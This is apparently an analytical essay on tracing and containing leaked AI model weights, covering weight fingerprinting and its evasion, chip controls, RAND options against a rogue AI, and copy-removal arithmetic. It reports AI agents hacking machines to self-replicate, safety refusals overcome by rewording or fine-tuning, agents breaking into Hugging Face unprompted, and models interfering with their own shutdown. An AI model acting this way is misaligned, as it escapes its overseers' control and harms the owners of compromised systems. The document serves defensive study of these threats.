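No leading developer's weights seem to have leaked to the public in 2025 or 2026. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the American agencies' warning in September 2026 was about distillation. This is only mildly reassuring. We know about the LLaMA and miqu leaks because the leakers wanted others to have the models, but a government that had stolen a model would have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

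### Recognising a copy from its weights

Anyone who wants to act against a suspicious model must first identify it. An exact copy is easy to recognise because its hash, a short code calculated from every bit of a file, matches the original's. A PyTorchKR writer checked LibreAGI's catalogue this way and found that all 33 entries matched the files on Hugging Face. But changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, so the method fails if someone fine-tunes the model or rounds its weights to save memory.

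A model fingerprint has to survive such changes. The most obvious approach is to compare the two sets of weights position by position and measure their similarity, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they have nothing in common. This works after light fine-tuning but not after heavy retraining. It also fails if a thief rearranges the weights, which can be done without changing the model's answers, just as reordering the rows of a spreadsheet doesn't change the total.

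*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how the weights process a text. A model turns its input into a long list of numbers, and each layer in turn changes the list a little. The method, TrFP, feeds the same 200 texts to both models and records three things at every layer: how large the change is relative to the list, how much that differs from the layer before, and how far the list has moved from where it started.

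This example calculation uses a toy model with two layers and a list of only two numbers. The length of a list (a, b) is √(a² + b²).

| | List | Size of the change | Relative change | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 4), length 5 | | | |
| After layer 1 | (6, 8), length 10 | 5 | 5 ÷ 5 = 1.0 | 5 |
| After layer 2 | (6, 13), length 14.3 | 5 | 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5 | 9.5 |

The relative change falls by 0.5 between the layers. If a thief swapped the two positions throughout the model, the list would start as (4, 3) instead of (3, 4), but every length in the table would stay the same, so rearranging the weights doesn't defeat TrFP. The complete fingerprint is less than 0.3 megabytes, so a developer could give it to investigators without sharing the model.

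Tang and colleagues tested how well both approaches withstand further training, using models that other people had made from Llama 2. They counted two models as related if their similarity was at least 0.5.

| Further training of Llama 2 | Direct comparison of weights | TrFP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens, on finance | 0.998 | 0.9996 |
| 13 billion tokens, in Chinese | 0.928 | 0.9995 |
| 500 billion tokens, on code | 0.533 | 0.9993 |
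| 700 billion tokens, on mathematics | 0.508 | 0.9995 |

After 700 billion tokens, the direct comparison could barely identify the model, while TrFP's score hardly changed. Cutting out large parts of the model lowered that score further, to about 0.88, but it was still well above the threshold.

The main test compared 14 original models with 56 candidates from the same seven families, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. TrFP identified all 98 related pairs and flagged none of the unrelated ones. An older method called REEF, which compares the lists of numbers at a single layer, also identified all the related pairs but wrongly flagged every unrelated one. Models that learn from similar text apparently represent it in similar ways, even when neither derives from the other.

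TrFP raised no false alarms in 672 pairs, but by a standard rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 672, or about 0.4%. The uncertainty is larger here because the pairs come from only seven families. At that rate, screening a million models could produce more than 4,000 false alarms. The largest model in the test had 14 billion weights, so we don't know how TrFP would do on one with a trillion.

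A thief who knows about TrFP could train the stolen model to evade it. Tang and colleagues succeeded in doing this when the thief knew which texts the owner would use. When the owner kept the texts secret, the similarity stayed above 0.5, and trying harder to lower it mostly made the model worse.

### Recognising a copy from its answers

*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) points out that methods that inspect the weights work only on models whose weights are already accessible. If a criminal group sells access to a stolen model through a website, investigators can only query it.

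They can still learn something from its mistakes. Two students who both write that Paris is the capital of France haven't necessarily copied from each other, but it looks suspicious if both write that it's Lyon. In *Stemma* (2026), Zhang, Safronov and Martin turned this into a test:

1. They put 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions to the original model, each with four possible answers. They repeated every question four times with the answers in a different order, in case the model simply likes answer A.
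2. They kept the questions where the model reliably preferred the same wrong answer and an unrelated model rarely chose it. From these they picked the best 40.
3. They put the 40 questions to the suspect model, again in four orders, and counted how many of the 160 replies matched the original's mistakes.

In one example, a fine-tuned version of the original model gave the same answer as the original on 39 of the 40 questions. An unrelated model matched it on 10, about what guessing would produce. When the 40 questions were picked at random, the fine-tuned version matched on 32 and the unrelated model on 21, so the test's ability to tell them apart depends mostly on choosing the questions well. Checking a suspected copy took 38 seconds.

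Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs of models, with the threshold set to wrongly flag no more than 1% of unrelated pairs. It found 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%), while four rival methods found between 7% and 19%. The rivals scored low partly because the test prompted some original models in one format and the suspect models in another. When the test used the same simple format throughout, the best rival found 82% and Stemma found 90%.

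Fine-tuning doesn't seem to seriously hinder this kind of test either. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes PROSE, a method that looks for a fingerprint in a model's answers on a particular subject, such as mathematics or medicine. PROSE still detected every copy after the copies were fine-tuned on four different datasets. The fingerprint appeared in answers to 87% to 99% of the relevant questions, and there were no false alarms on other subjects.

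A 1% false-alarm rate is good for checking one suspect and poor for searching the internet. Suppose that investigators test 10,000 AI services, one of which secretly runs the leaked model:

Expected false alarms = 9,999 × 1% ≈ 100

Chance of flagging the real one = 88%

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be right. Investigators would need a second test, or other evidence such as payment records, to narrow the list. Zhang and colleagues say nobody should base an accusation on a Stemma score alone.

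They also assume that the person running the model isn't trying to hide what it is. That is reasonable for a company that has broken a licence, but less so for a thief. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) acted as a dishonest host and evaded ten published fingerprinting methods, eight of them every time, without making the model much less useful. The study predates Stemma and PROSE, so it doesn't show whether they could be evaded too. Still, a method's detection rate is probably highest in tests where nobody tries to evade it.

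Nasery and colleagues also mention a case where this kind of test worked. In 2024 outsiders put questions to a new model called Llama3-V and concluded that its makers had taken it from another team's model without credit. The makers withdrew it. But Llama3-V was public, and its makers had reputations to lose. If a gang runs a stolen model on one rented server for its own use, nobody else can inspect the weights or query the model, so a fingerprint can't identify it.

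Fingerprints are therefore more useful for confirming a suspicion than for finding a copy, because someone must first identify a suspect server or company by other means. If police seize a server in an ordinary investigation, they can establish whether the model on its disks derives from the stolen one. If an informant names a company, the developer can buy an account there and ask its 40 questions.

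### Denying the hardware

Since anyone holding the weights needs chips to run them, governments could try to control the chips instead, for example by making cloud companies check who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to do this for foreign customers. The companies would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

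Identity checks would give investigators a name for a suspicious server, but it might belong to a front company or to someone whose account the attacker had taken over. The reporting requirement would do little about a leak because it covered training, and someone who runs a leaked model on a single server isn't training anything. A cloud company doesn't usually look at what its customers compute, and hospitals and banks would object if it did.

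American export rules on AI chips have changed direction several times. Since October 2022 companies have needed a licence to sell the best AI chips to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world and, for the first time, to the weights of the most capable closed models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind that rule. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so an ordinary server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, enough to hold a trillion weights at 8 bits each.

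The rules also left a gap, because renting a chip in another country over the internet didn't count as exporting it. The House of Representatives voted in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access.

Other proposals would keep track of chips after the sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill that American legislators introduced in May 2025, proposed to require location checks for exported AI chips. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a message that only this chip can answer correctly, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in a fibre-optic cable travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds sets a limit on the distance:

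200,000 km per second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The time a chip takes to reply to a signal sets a limit on how far away it can be. It could be much closer, since equipment along the route causes delays. The check can therefore show that a chip is still in roughly the right part of the world, or at least give grounds for suspicion if the chip stops answering. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software for locating its chips, which customers could choose to install.

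Location checks are meant to catch chip smugglers, so they would help against a leaked copy only if its holder needed smuggled chips. If a criminal rented a chip in a legitimate Frankfurt datacentre to run stolen weights, it would still pass every check, because the checks show only where the chip is.

The numbers are also against anyone who wants to stop a single copy from running. The world has millions of suitable chips. If there were ten million, this is how much of the stock the two operations from the earlier examples would need:

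| | Chips | Share of ten million | Power for the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eight-chip server | 8 | 0.00008% | About 14 kilowatts |
| A thousand such servers | 8,000 | 0.08% | About 14 megawatts |

Controls would have to work almost perfectly everywhere, including on second-hand sales and older chips, to keep a holder from getting eight chips. Even the bigger operation needs less than a thousandth of the stock, but it is much harder to hide. It would use fourteen megawatts before cooling, about as much as 12,000 American homes use on average. A cloud company would notice a new customer who asked for 8,000 chips, if only because it would check whether the customer could pay.

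A patient holder could spread the thousand servers over many providers, accounts and countries. This works better for running a model than for training one, since separate conversations don't need to exchange data. But it also requires many more contracts and payments, and creates many more chances for someone to become suspicious. Hardware controls can probably limit how many instances a criminal group runs at once and make each one more expensive. They can do much less against a state that already has its own datacentres.

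Leaked copies of smaller models are harder to trace and keep from running. Controls that track the newest chips would miss a model that fits on a single A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

### Copies that spread by themselves

A model that can break into other people's computers wouldn't need to rent any. In May 2026 Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI abilities, published an experiment in which models did this. An agent had to find a weakness in another machine, break in, copy a set of weights across and start a working model there. The researchers then checked that the new copy answered prompts.

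| Model controlling the agent | Weights it copied | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 6–19% |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that Claude and GPT copied Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, because they had no access to their own weights. The experiment showed that a closed model could install an open one on someone else's machine, but it did not involve stealing a closed model.

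Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% within twelve months, and that of OpenAI's models from 0% to 33%.

Palisade also found that a successful copy could go on to attack the next machine. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports the researchers' view that shutting down one infected computer wouldn't be enough if the model had already made copies elsewhere. But the 81% doesn't carry over from one machine to the next, because what Claude left behind was Qwen. If the larger Qwen model took over and succeeded 19% of the time, its best result, the odds for a chain of three would be:

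81% × 19% × 19% ≈ 3%

A copy can make more than one attempt, of course. What matters for the spread is the average number of new copies that each one makes before somebody finds it:

New copies per copy = targets attacked × success rate

The number of copies grows if each copy makes more than one new copy on average. To do that, a copy has to attack more than three suitable machines if 33% of attacks succeed, or 17 if 6% do.

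The main difficulty in spreading a leaked model is finding suitable machines. Palisade's targets had many deliberate security holes and hardware that could run the model. Most computers on the internet lack such hardware. The Mirai malware could take over 600,000 household devices because it was tiny and ran on almost anything, while even the smaller Qwen model needed a chip that costs thousands of dollars. Companies that own such chips tend to use them, so they might well notice if one became slow or unavailable.

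Experts interviewed by Live Science made similar points. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI at a Swiss business school, called the result "more a worm with a planner attached" (a worm is malware that spreads from one computer to the next). The weight file was about 119 gigabytes, which takes some 16 minutes to send at a gigabit per second. The experts thought that moving so much data through a monitored company network would attract attention. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said that a model as powerful as Mythos would need too many resources to feasibly copy itself this way. Watkins was more worried about criminals who use agents to speed up ordinary attacks.

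Critics also stressed that the researchers had told the models to replicate and given them the tools. This criticism is somewhat weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, but there is no evidence that those agents tried to copy their own weights.

The objection about size will probably weaken as smaller models improve. In Palisade's test, the model with 27 billion weights did better than the one with 122 billion. Guan (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, warns of malware that works out a new attack for each target. An ordinary worm can't get into a computer once someone has patched the flaw it uses. A worm that can look for another flaw would be harder to stop, and defenders might have to go after the machines it runs on.

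### If copies were everywhere

RAND has looked at what a government could still do if a dangerous model were already running on unknown machines all over the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assumes an AI that threatens humanity or the survival of the US government, and considers three drastic measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice. Vermeer told Vox that people suggest "wild options" without asking whether they would work (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026).

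The first is to explode nuclear weapons in space. The explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can create damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. A pulse strong enough to be useful covers about 100,000 square kilometres, so it takes a great many weapons to reach even a tenth of the world's land:

150 million km² × 10% ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions

Nobody knows how much equipment an electromagnetic pulse would destroy. A windowless, metal-clad building cuts the pulse's strength to a tenth, and many datacentres are similar. The pulse would probably do more damage to power grids, which people would need to fight back. Other nuclear states might also mistake it for the start of a war. Vermeer concludes that if the targets are known, cutting their power would be better.

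The second measure is to shut down the internet, which would stop the copies from spreading and coordinating. The system that translates names like "example.com" into numerical addresses depends on 13 root servers, and nine of the twelve organisations that run them are based in the United States. Without the root servers, most lookups would fail within about a day, as the temporary records kept by other servers expired. But people need those names more than software does, and an AI could store the numerical addresses it needed.

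Switching off the routes between networks would be more effective, but it would require control of nearly all the large companies that carry the world's traffic, many of them outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and the main groups of undersea cables might disrupt most traffic, but there are more than a thousand exchange points and 600 cables (some still planned), as well as satellites and private lines. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI, because every copy that already had its weights and power could keep running. People would have to hunt down those copies without using the internet.

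The third idea is to use software against the copies. A "digital vermin" program would multiply and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would try to delete it from infected machines. Vermeer thinks these are relatively more likely to work than the other two ideas, but nobody has built them, and a hunter autonomous enough to succeed might be hard to control. Its advantage would be that its owners could run it on whole datacentres, while the rogue AI would have only the computing power it could steal. A country that had destroyed its own datacentres to try to stop the leak would have lost this advantage.

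Vermeer looked only at measures with global reach and deliberately left out local ones, such as isolating a network, so the results are of little use for judging a leak that has reached only three servers. For the extreme case, Vermeer concludes that none of the options is reliable and that governments should focus on prevention and on plans agreed with other countries beforehand.

Responders would also have to identify the attacker. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, run four times, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. In the second round, set about a week later, RAND told them that the attack came from uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's computers. Many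 participants then thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible, and they asked for faster ways to analyse such attacks, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed plan made in advance.

Model fingerprints could help investigators trace a leaked copy to its developer. If they obtained an infected machine with the weights on it, they could check within hours whether the model derived from, say, one of OpenAI's, and would then know which developer to call for help. But the fingerprint would not show whether a foreign government, a gang or the model's own agents had put the weights there. To find out who was responsible, investigators would still need traditional evidence from logs, payments and informants.

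## Do the lessons about leaders carry over to copied weights?

Investigators looking for whoever is behind a leaked copy can draw on what police and soldiers have learned about gangs and armed groups, but the copy itself is a different sort of target. This table applies the six predictors of survival to all three cases. Its last column shows what each predictor implies for a leaked copy if someone destroys the original compute.

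| Predictor | Armed group | Botnet | Leaked weights | Points towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaceability of the centre | A successor has to win the members' acceptance | Operators need another server that the bots can find | Any complete copy can do what the original did | Survival |
| Outside support | Allies and sympathisers give money and shelter | Customers pay, and some hosting companies ignore complaints | The holder or a cloud company supplies chips and power | Survival, unless the holder loses the hardware |
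| Spread of skills and resources | Only a few members may know how to build a bomb | Each bot has the malware but waits for orders | Each copy has all the model's abilities but no chips | Survival, if the holder has chips |
| Prior preparation | Members agree on a successor | The malware contains a list of spare servers | Someone keeps a second copy on a disk | Survival |
| Speed of repair | Weeks to years | Hours to months | About an hour on a suitable machine, plus the time to find one | Survival, if machines are available |
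| Dependence on something only the centre supplies | Orders, money or inspiration | Instructions | Nothing to keep running, but updates to keep up with newer models | Survival, with slow ageing |

Every row points towards survival, but together they are weaker evidence than six separate findings would be, because most of them follow from the fact that a complete copy contains everything the original did. That fact is much more certain than anything researchers know about armed groups. Researchers had to guess how secret organisations worked, and they still disagree about several of the predictors. Anyone with a copy of the weights can test whether it works on its own by disconnecting the computer from the network and sending the model a prompt.

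### Where the comparison fails

Al-Qaida took a month and a half to name Ayman al-Zawahiri as its leader after Osama bin Laden's death. Price found this odd, since the group knew that bin Laden was America's top target. Aum Shinrikyo did worse. It lost its direction after its leader, Asahara, was arrested, and it lost more than 90% of its members during the 1990s. Leaked weights don't have a succession problem, because a copy starts with all of the original's abilities and nobody has to accept it as the successor.

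According to Stanford University Press' *Table of Contents for Leadership Decapitation*, which summarises Jordan's book, removing a group's top leader is more likely to end its activity than removing someone just below. This difference doesn't carry over to copied weights, because the files are identical and the developer's copy matters no more than any other.

Identical copies can get different results. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the Palisade experiment, in which models copied weights onto other machines. When the larger Qwen model refused no part of the task, it succeeded in 19% of attempts on the first machine, and its copies succeeded in 9% on the second and 6% on the third. The copies gained full control of the second and third machines more than 90% of the time, compared with 64% for the first, so they hadn't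 become worse at breaking in. The largest drop came at the next step, when the agent was supposed to start a second agent to copy the model across. About half of the runs that had gained control of the second machine, and about two-thirds of those that had gained control of the third, never started the second agent.

Weights also have no morale. Fear of drones made some al-Qaida members desert, and LockBit's affiliates left after police exposed them, but a copy of the weights on a server will keep responding to prompts whatever happens to the other copies.

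The nearest equivalent to desertion is a refusal by the model. In the Palisade experiment, the larger Qwen model refused 62% of the time at the first machine, never at the second and 78% at the third. A developer's safety training might therefore interrupt some attempts to spread, but not reliably. Rewording the task often overcame the refusals, and anyone who holds the weights can remove them by fine-tuning.

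Copied weights are easier to attack than leaders in one respect, which is that nobody will avenge a deleted file. Jordan mentions the killing of Yahya Ayyash, Hamas' chief bomb maker, which led to four bus bombings that killed more than fifty people. A country might well retaliate if its datacentre were bombed, though.

It is less clear whether copies of a model would take one another's side. *How to Count AIs* (2026) doubts that all copies of a model count as a single agent, and if they don't, the original gains nothing when a copy escapes. But the paper also cites tests in which some models interfered with their own shutdown, and did so more often after researchers told them that no other copy existed. The existence of copies therefore seems to affect what at least some models do. Defenders can't assume that copies would cooperate, or that destroying the original would deter the rest.

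Another difference is that a leaked model needs chips and power, which people can often do without. A fighter can hide in a village for years with a rifle and some food, but a model stops as soon as its server loses power. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even an AI far more capable than people would have to work within the limits of computation and physics. In War on the Rocks, Clarke also advised going after insurgents' supply lines, and that advice suits leaked weights better than it suits insurgents.

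A copied model needs power only while it is running. A disk in a drawer uses none, and the model on it will work just as well in five years. Price counted a terrorist group as ended after two quiet years, but after the same quiet period we would know almost nothing about whether someone still has the disk.

Much of the research on leaders applies to the people who hold a copy. A gang may fall apart after its boss goes to prison, and frightened members may tell the police where the server is. Whoever picked up the disk would then have the weights. A stolen model that earns money should attract plenty of people willing to take it over, as the top job in a drug cartel does.

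### Where it holds

Seizing a control server works when the bots can do nothing without instructions. *Reconstruction of C&C Channel for P2P Botnet* (2019) describes botnets as more robust when infected machines pass commands directly to one another. Leaked copies of a model are even more independent, because each can work without hearing from the others. Even with botnets, the benefit of a seizure tends to fade. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) cites research in which most takedowns had little effect after six weeks.

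Copies can become dependent again if they get something from a shared source. In most of Palisade's successful attempts, the agent copied the weights directly from the machine it started on. In a smaller number, it downloaded them from Hugging Face, though nobody had suggested it. Taking the files off Hugging Face would have blocked that route, but it wouldn't have stopped any copy that was already running.

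How widely skills are spread matters for weights as it does for armed groups. Every copy has the model's skills, but the know-how for building a better model stays mostly with the developer's staff. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that relatively few researchers can push the frontier forward, but warns that a model able to do AI research could make rapid progress just by running. A thief who stole such a model would get some of the know-how with the weights.

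The lesson about speed of repair also carries over, and it is the easiest of the three to quantify. Csárdi, Young and colleagues asked in *Self-Repairing Peer-to-Peer Networks* whether a file-sharing network could keep working by following a simple repair rule while an attacker continuously removed its most active members. The similar question for leaked weights is whether defenders can remove copies faster than new ones appear.

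### Finding every copy

All the numbers in this model are assumptions. Suppose first that the number of leaked copies is fixed, and that investigators have a 90% chance of finding and deleting each one, regardless of whether they succeed with the others.

Chance of removing all 3 copies = 0.9³ ≈ 73%

Chance of removing all 20 copies = 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

With 20 copies, investigators miss two on average. They would need a 98.4% chance of removing each copy to have a 73% chance of removing all 20. Destroying the original datacentre doesn't improve any of these figures, because the developer's copy isn't one of the 3 or the 20.

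Ninety per cent is also a generous estimate. A running copy uses power, leaves payment records and may attract attention through what it does. A copy stored on a disk does none of these things, so the chance of finding it could be close to zero.

Investigators also wouldn't know how many copies there were. If they found three, they couldn't tell whether they had all of them or three out of twenty. Biologists face the same problem when they count fish in a lake, and they solve it by comparing two separate catches. Suppose one team of investigators finds 12 copies, another finds 10, and 8 are on both lists:

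Estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

Together the teams have found 14, so about one is missing. But if both teams search only rented servers, they will miss the disks and the estimate will be too low.

### When the copies multiply

Now suppose that there are 100 copies and that the number grows by 10% a day, either because people share the files or because agents install them. Defenders remove a fixed share each day:

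Copies tomorrow = copies today × (1 + growth − removal)

If defenders remove 5% of copies a day, the number of copies grows by 5% a day and doubles in about 14 days. If they remove 15%, it falls by 5% a day and halves in about 14 days. The table also includes two cases in which someone destroys the origin, which is counted as one of the 100 copies. In the last row, the origin had been supplying seven of every ten new copies, so destroying it cuts daily growth from 10% to 3%.

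| | Start | After 14 days | After 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% removed a day | 100 | 198 | 392 |
| 15% removed a day | 100 | 49 | 24 |
| 5% removed a day, origin destroyed | 99 | 196 | 388 |
| 5% removed a day, origin destroyed after supplying most new copies | 99 | 75 | 56 |

In the third row, destroying the origin removes one copy, and the others replace it in about five hours. Destroying the origin reverses the trend only in the last row, and only if the remaining copies can't find another source. An origin could supply new copies if it was running the agents that broke into other people's machines, or if an insider was still sending files out. Analysts could check by tracing where new copies come from.

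How fast would defenders have to be? Air and colleagues say that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect a break-in. If half the copies last 10 days, defenders are removing about 6.7% a day:

1 − 0.5^(1 ÷ 10) ≈ 6.7%

Each copy would then have to make a new one only about every 15 days to keep the number steady. In the experiment, one model made three copies in a row, on machines on three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. But the researchers had provided weak targets with suitable chips, which would be harder to find in the real world. A company might also notice a model using its chips in much less than 10 days.

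### If one clue leads to many copies

The 12% figure assumes that finding one copy doesn't make investigators more likely to find the others. But copies may have something in common, such as a payment account or a cloud provider. If a single clue gave investigators a 90% chance of finding all 20 copies and a 10% chance of finding none, they would still miss two copies on average, but their chance of finding every copy would be 90% instead of 12%.

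A more realistic case is somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that police obtain a list of everyone who received the files and can delete every copy on it. Otherwise they search for each copy separately:

50% × 100% + 50% × 12% ≈ 56%

Investigators should look for shared records before they do anything that warns the holders. *Reconstruction of C&C Channel for P2P Botnet* notes that it is easier to count the members of a botnet with a central server, because researchers can spy on the server. If leaked copies contact a central machine, defenders may learn more by leaving it running for at least a few days than by dismantling it immediately.

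Copies can also share a protection. If all 20 are inside one country's military datacentres, investigators may learn about every one but be unable to delete any.

### Four situations

Whether to shut down the datacentre or trace copies first depends on where the weights are.

| Situation | What shutting the datacentre achieves | What tracing achieves | What to do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights never left | Stops the model, if the shutdown covers every site that runs it | Checks that nothing left | Shut down |
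| A state holds one copy | Blocks another theft, as cutting off access would | Shows whom to negotiate with or guard against | Trace |
| The files are public | Almost nothing | Finds some of the people who use the model to do harm | Trace, but strengthen defences before either |
| Copies run and spread by themselves | A great deal if the origin supplies new copies, otherwise very little | Reduces the number if removal is faster than growth | Trace, unless the origin is supplying copies |

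If the weights never left, switching the model off is enough, and it preserves the logs that investigators need to check whether anything did leave. The OpenAI incident reported by O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* is probably such a case. Other governments may still have doubts. Barnett points out that ordinary training puts many copies of a model on different chips and saves many checkpoints. Even with tamper-proof logs, the developer might secretly extract a copy from its own hardware. He calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

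A state that holds one copy of the weights will probably soon make backups. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading beyond a small group, but that it would be extremely hard to verify that nobody had made more copies. Finding a copy also doesn't ensure its removal. If investigators had a 90% chance of finding the copy and then a 5% chance of getting the state to delete it, the overall chance of deletion would be 4.5%.

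Tracing should still come first because the victim needs to know which state to deal with. The developer should cut off the thief's access at the same time, which doesn't require closing the datacentre. After that, the options are mostly diplomatic. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent for intrusive checks between rivals. The treaties let the United States and the Soviet Union monitor each other's nuclear sites, but missiles are much harder to copy than model weights.

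Once the weights are public, shutting down the datacentre would deprive the developer's customers of the model while everyone else could still download it. To prevent people from running it, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult. Patching software and screening orders for dangerous biological materials would help against every copy, including those nobody has found.

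Tracing can still catch particular users, but even the company whose hardware runs a model may not know which model it is. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours*, reports that in November an intruder replaced a model that the company Prime Intellect was hosting for customers. The replacement used public weights that someone had altered to remove refusals. Capability tests couldn't reveal the swap because the replacement did as well as the original. Comparing the hash of the files on the server with the original's should have revealed it. Cloud companies could run that check routinely on the models they offer, but it wouldn't catch a customer who rents a bare server and loads an altered copy.

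**Copies run and spread by themselves.** When Palisade's results came out, a cybersecurity expert told The Guardian that, as far as he knew, nobody had done this with language models outside a laboratory (Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*). If copies do start spreading this way, responders should immediately check whether agents in the original datacentre are launching the attacks. If they are, the developer should stop the model there first, since agents could attack far more targets from a frontier developer's hardware than from a few stolen servers. If not, closing the datacentre would take staff time away from removing copies, and staff might also want its chips for the search.

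### The best case for striking the origin anyway

The model counts every copy equally, which understates how much the original datacentre may matter. Suppose the developer runs the model on a thousand servers and three thieves run it on one server each:

Share of running capacity at the origin = 1,000 ÷ 1,003 ≈ 99.7%

Destroying the original compute would leave all three leaked copies intact, but it would stop nearly all the work the model was doing. If the danger came from a hundred thousand agents attacking companies at once, this would greatly reduce the harm, and the thieves would need time and money to replace even part of that capacity. It would help little if the danger was that someone might ask the model how to make a biological weapon, because one server is enough for that.

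The original datacentre may also be the only place where the model can help build a more dangerous successor. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which a thief with a single server doesn't have. A strike could be worthwhile even after a leak if the next model would be much more dangerous than the one that leaked.

None of this justifies a strike when the developer is willing to switch the model off. A strike can be justified only if the operator refuses to do so or has lost control, for example if a hostile government is using the model to attack other countries. Even then, a strike isn't justified if cutting the site's power or network connection would achieve the same result, since that would do less damage and preserve more evidence.

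A strike could also lead the holders of leaked copies to make more, since they would know that someone is willing to use force and copying the files again takes only a few hours. If three copies became twenty, the chance of removing them all would drop from 73% to 12%. An attacker who already knew where the three copies were could avoid this by seizing them first.
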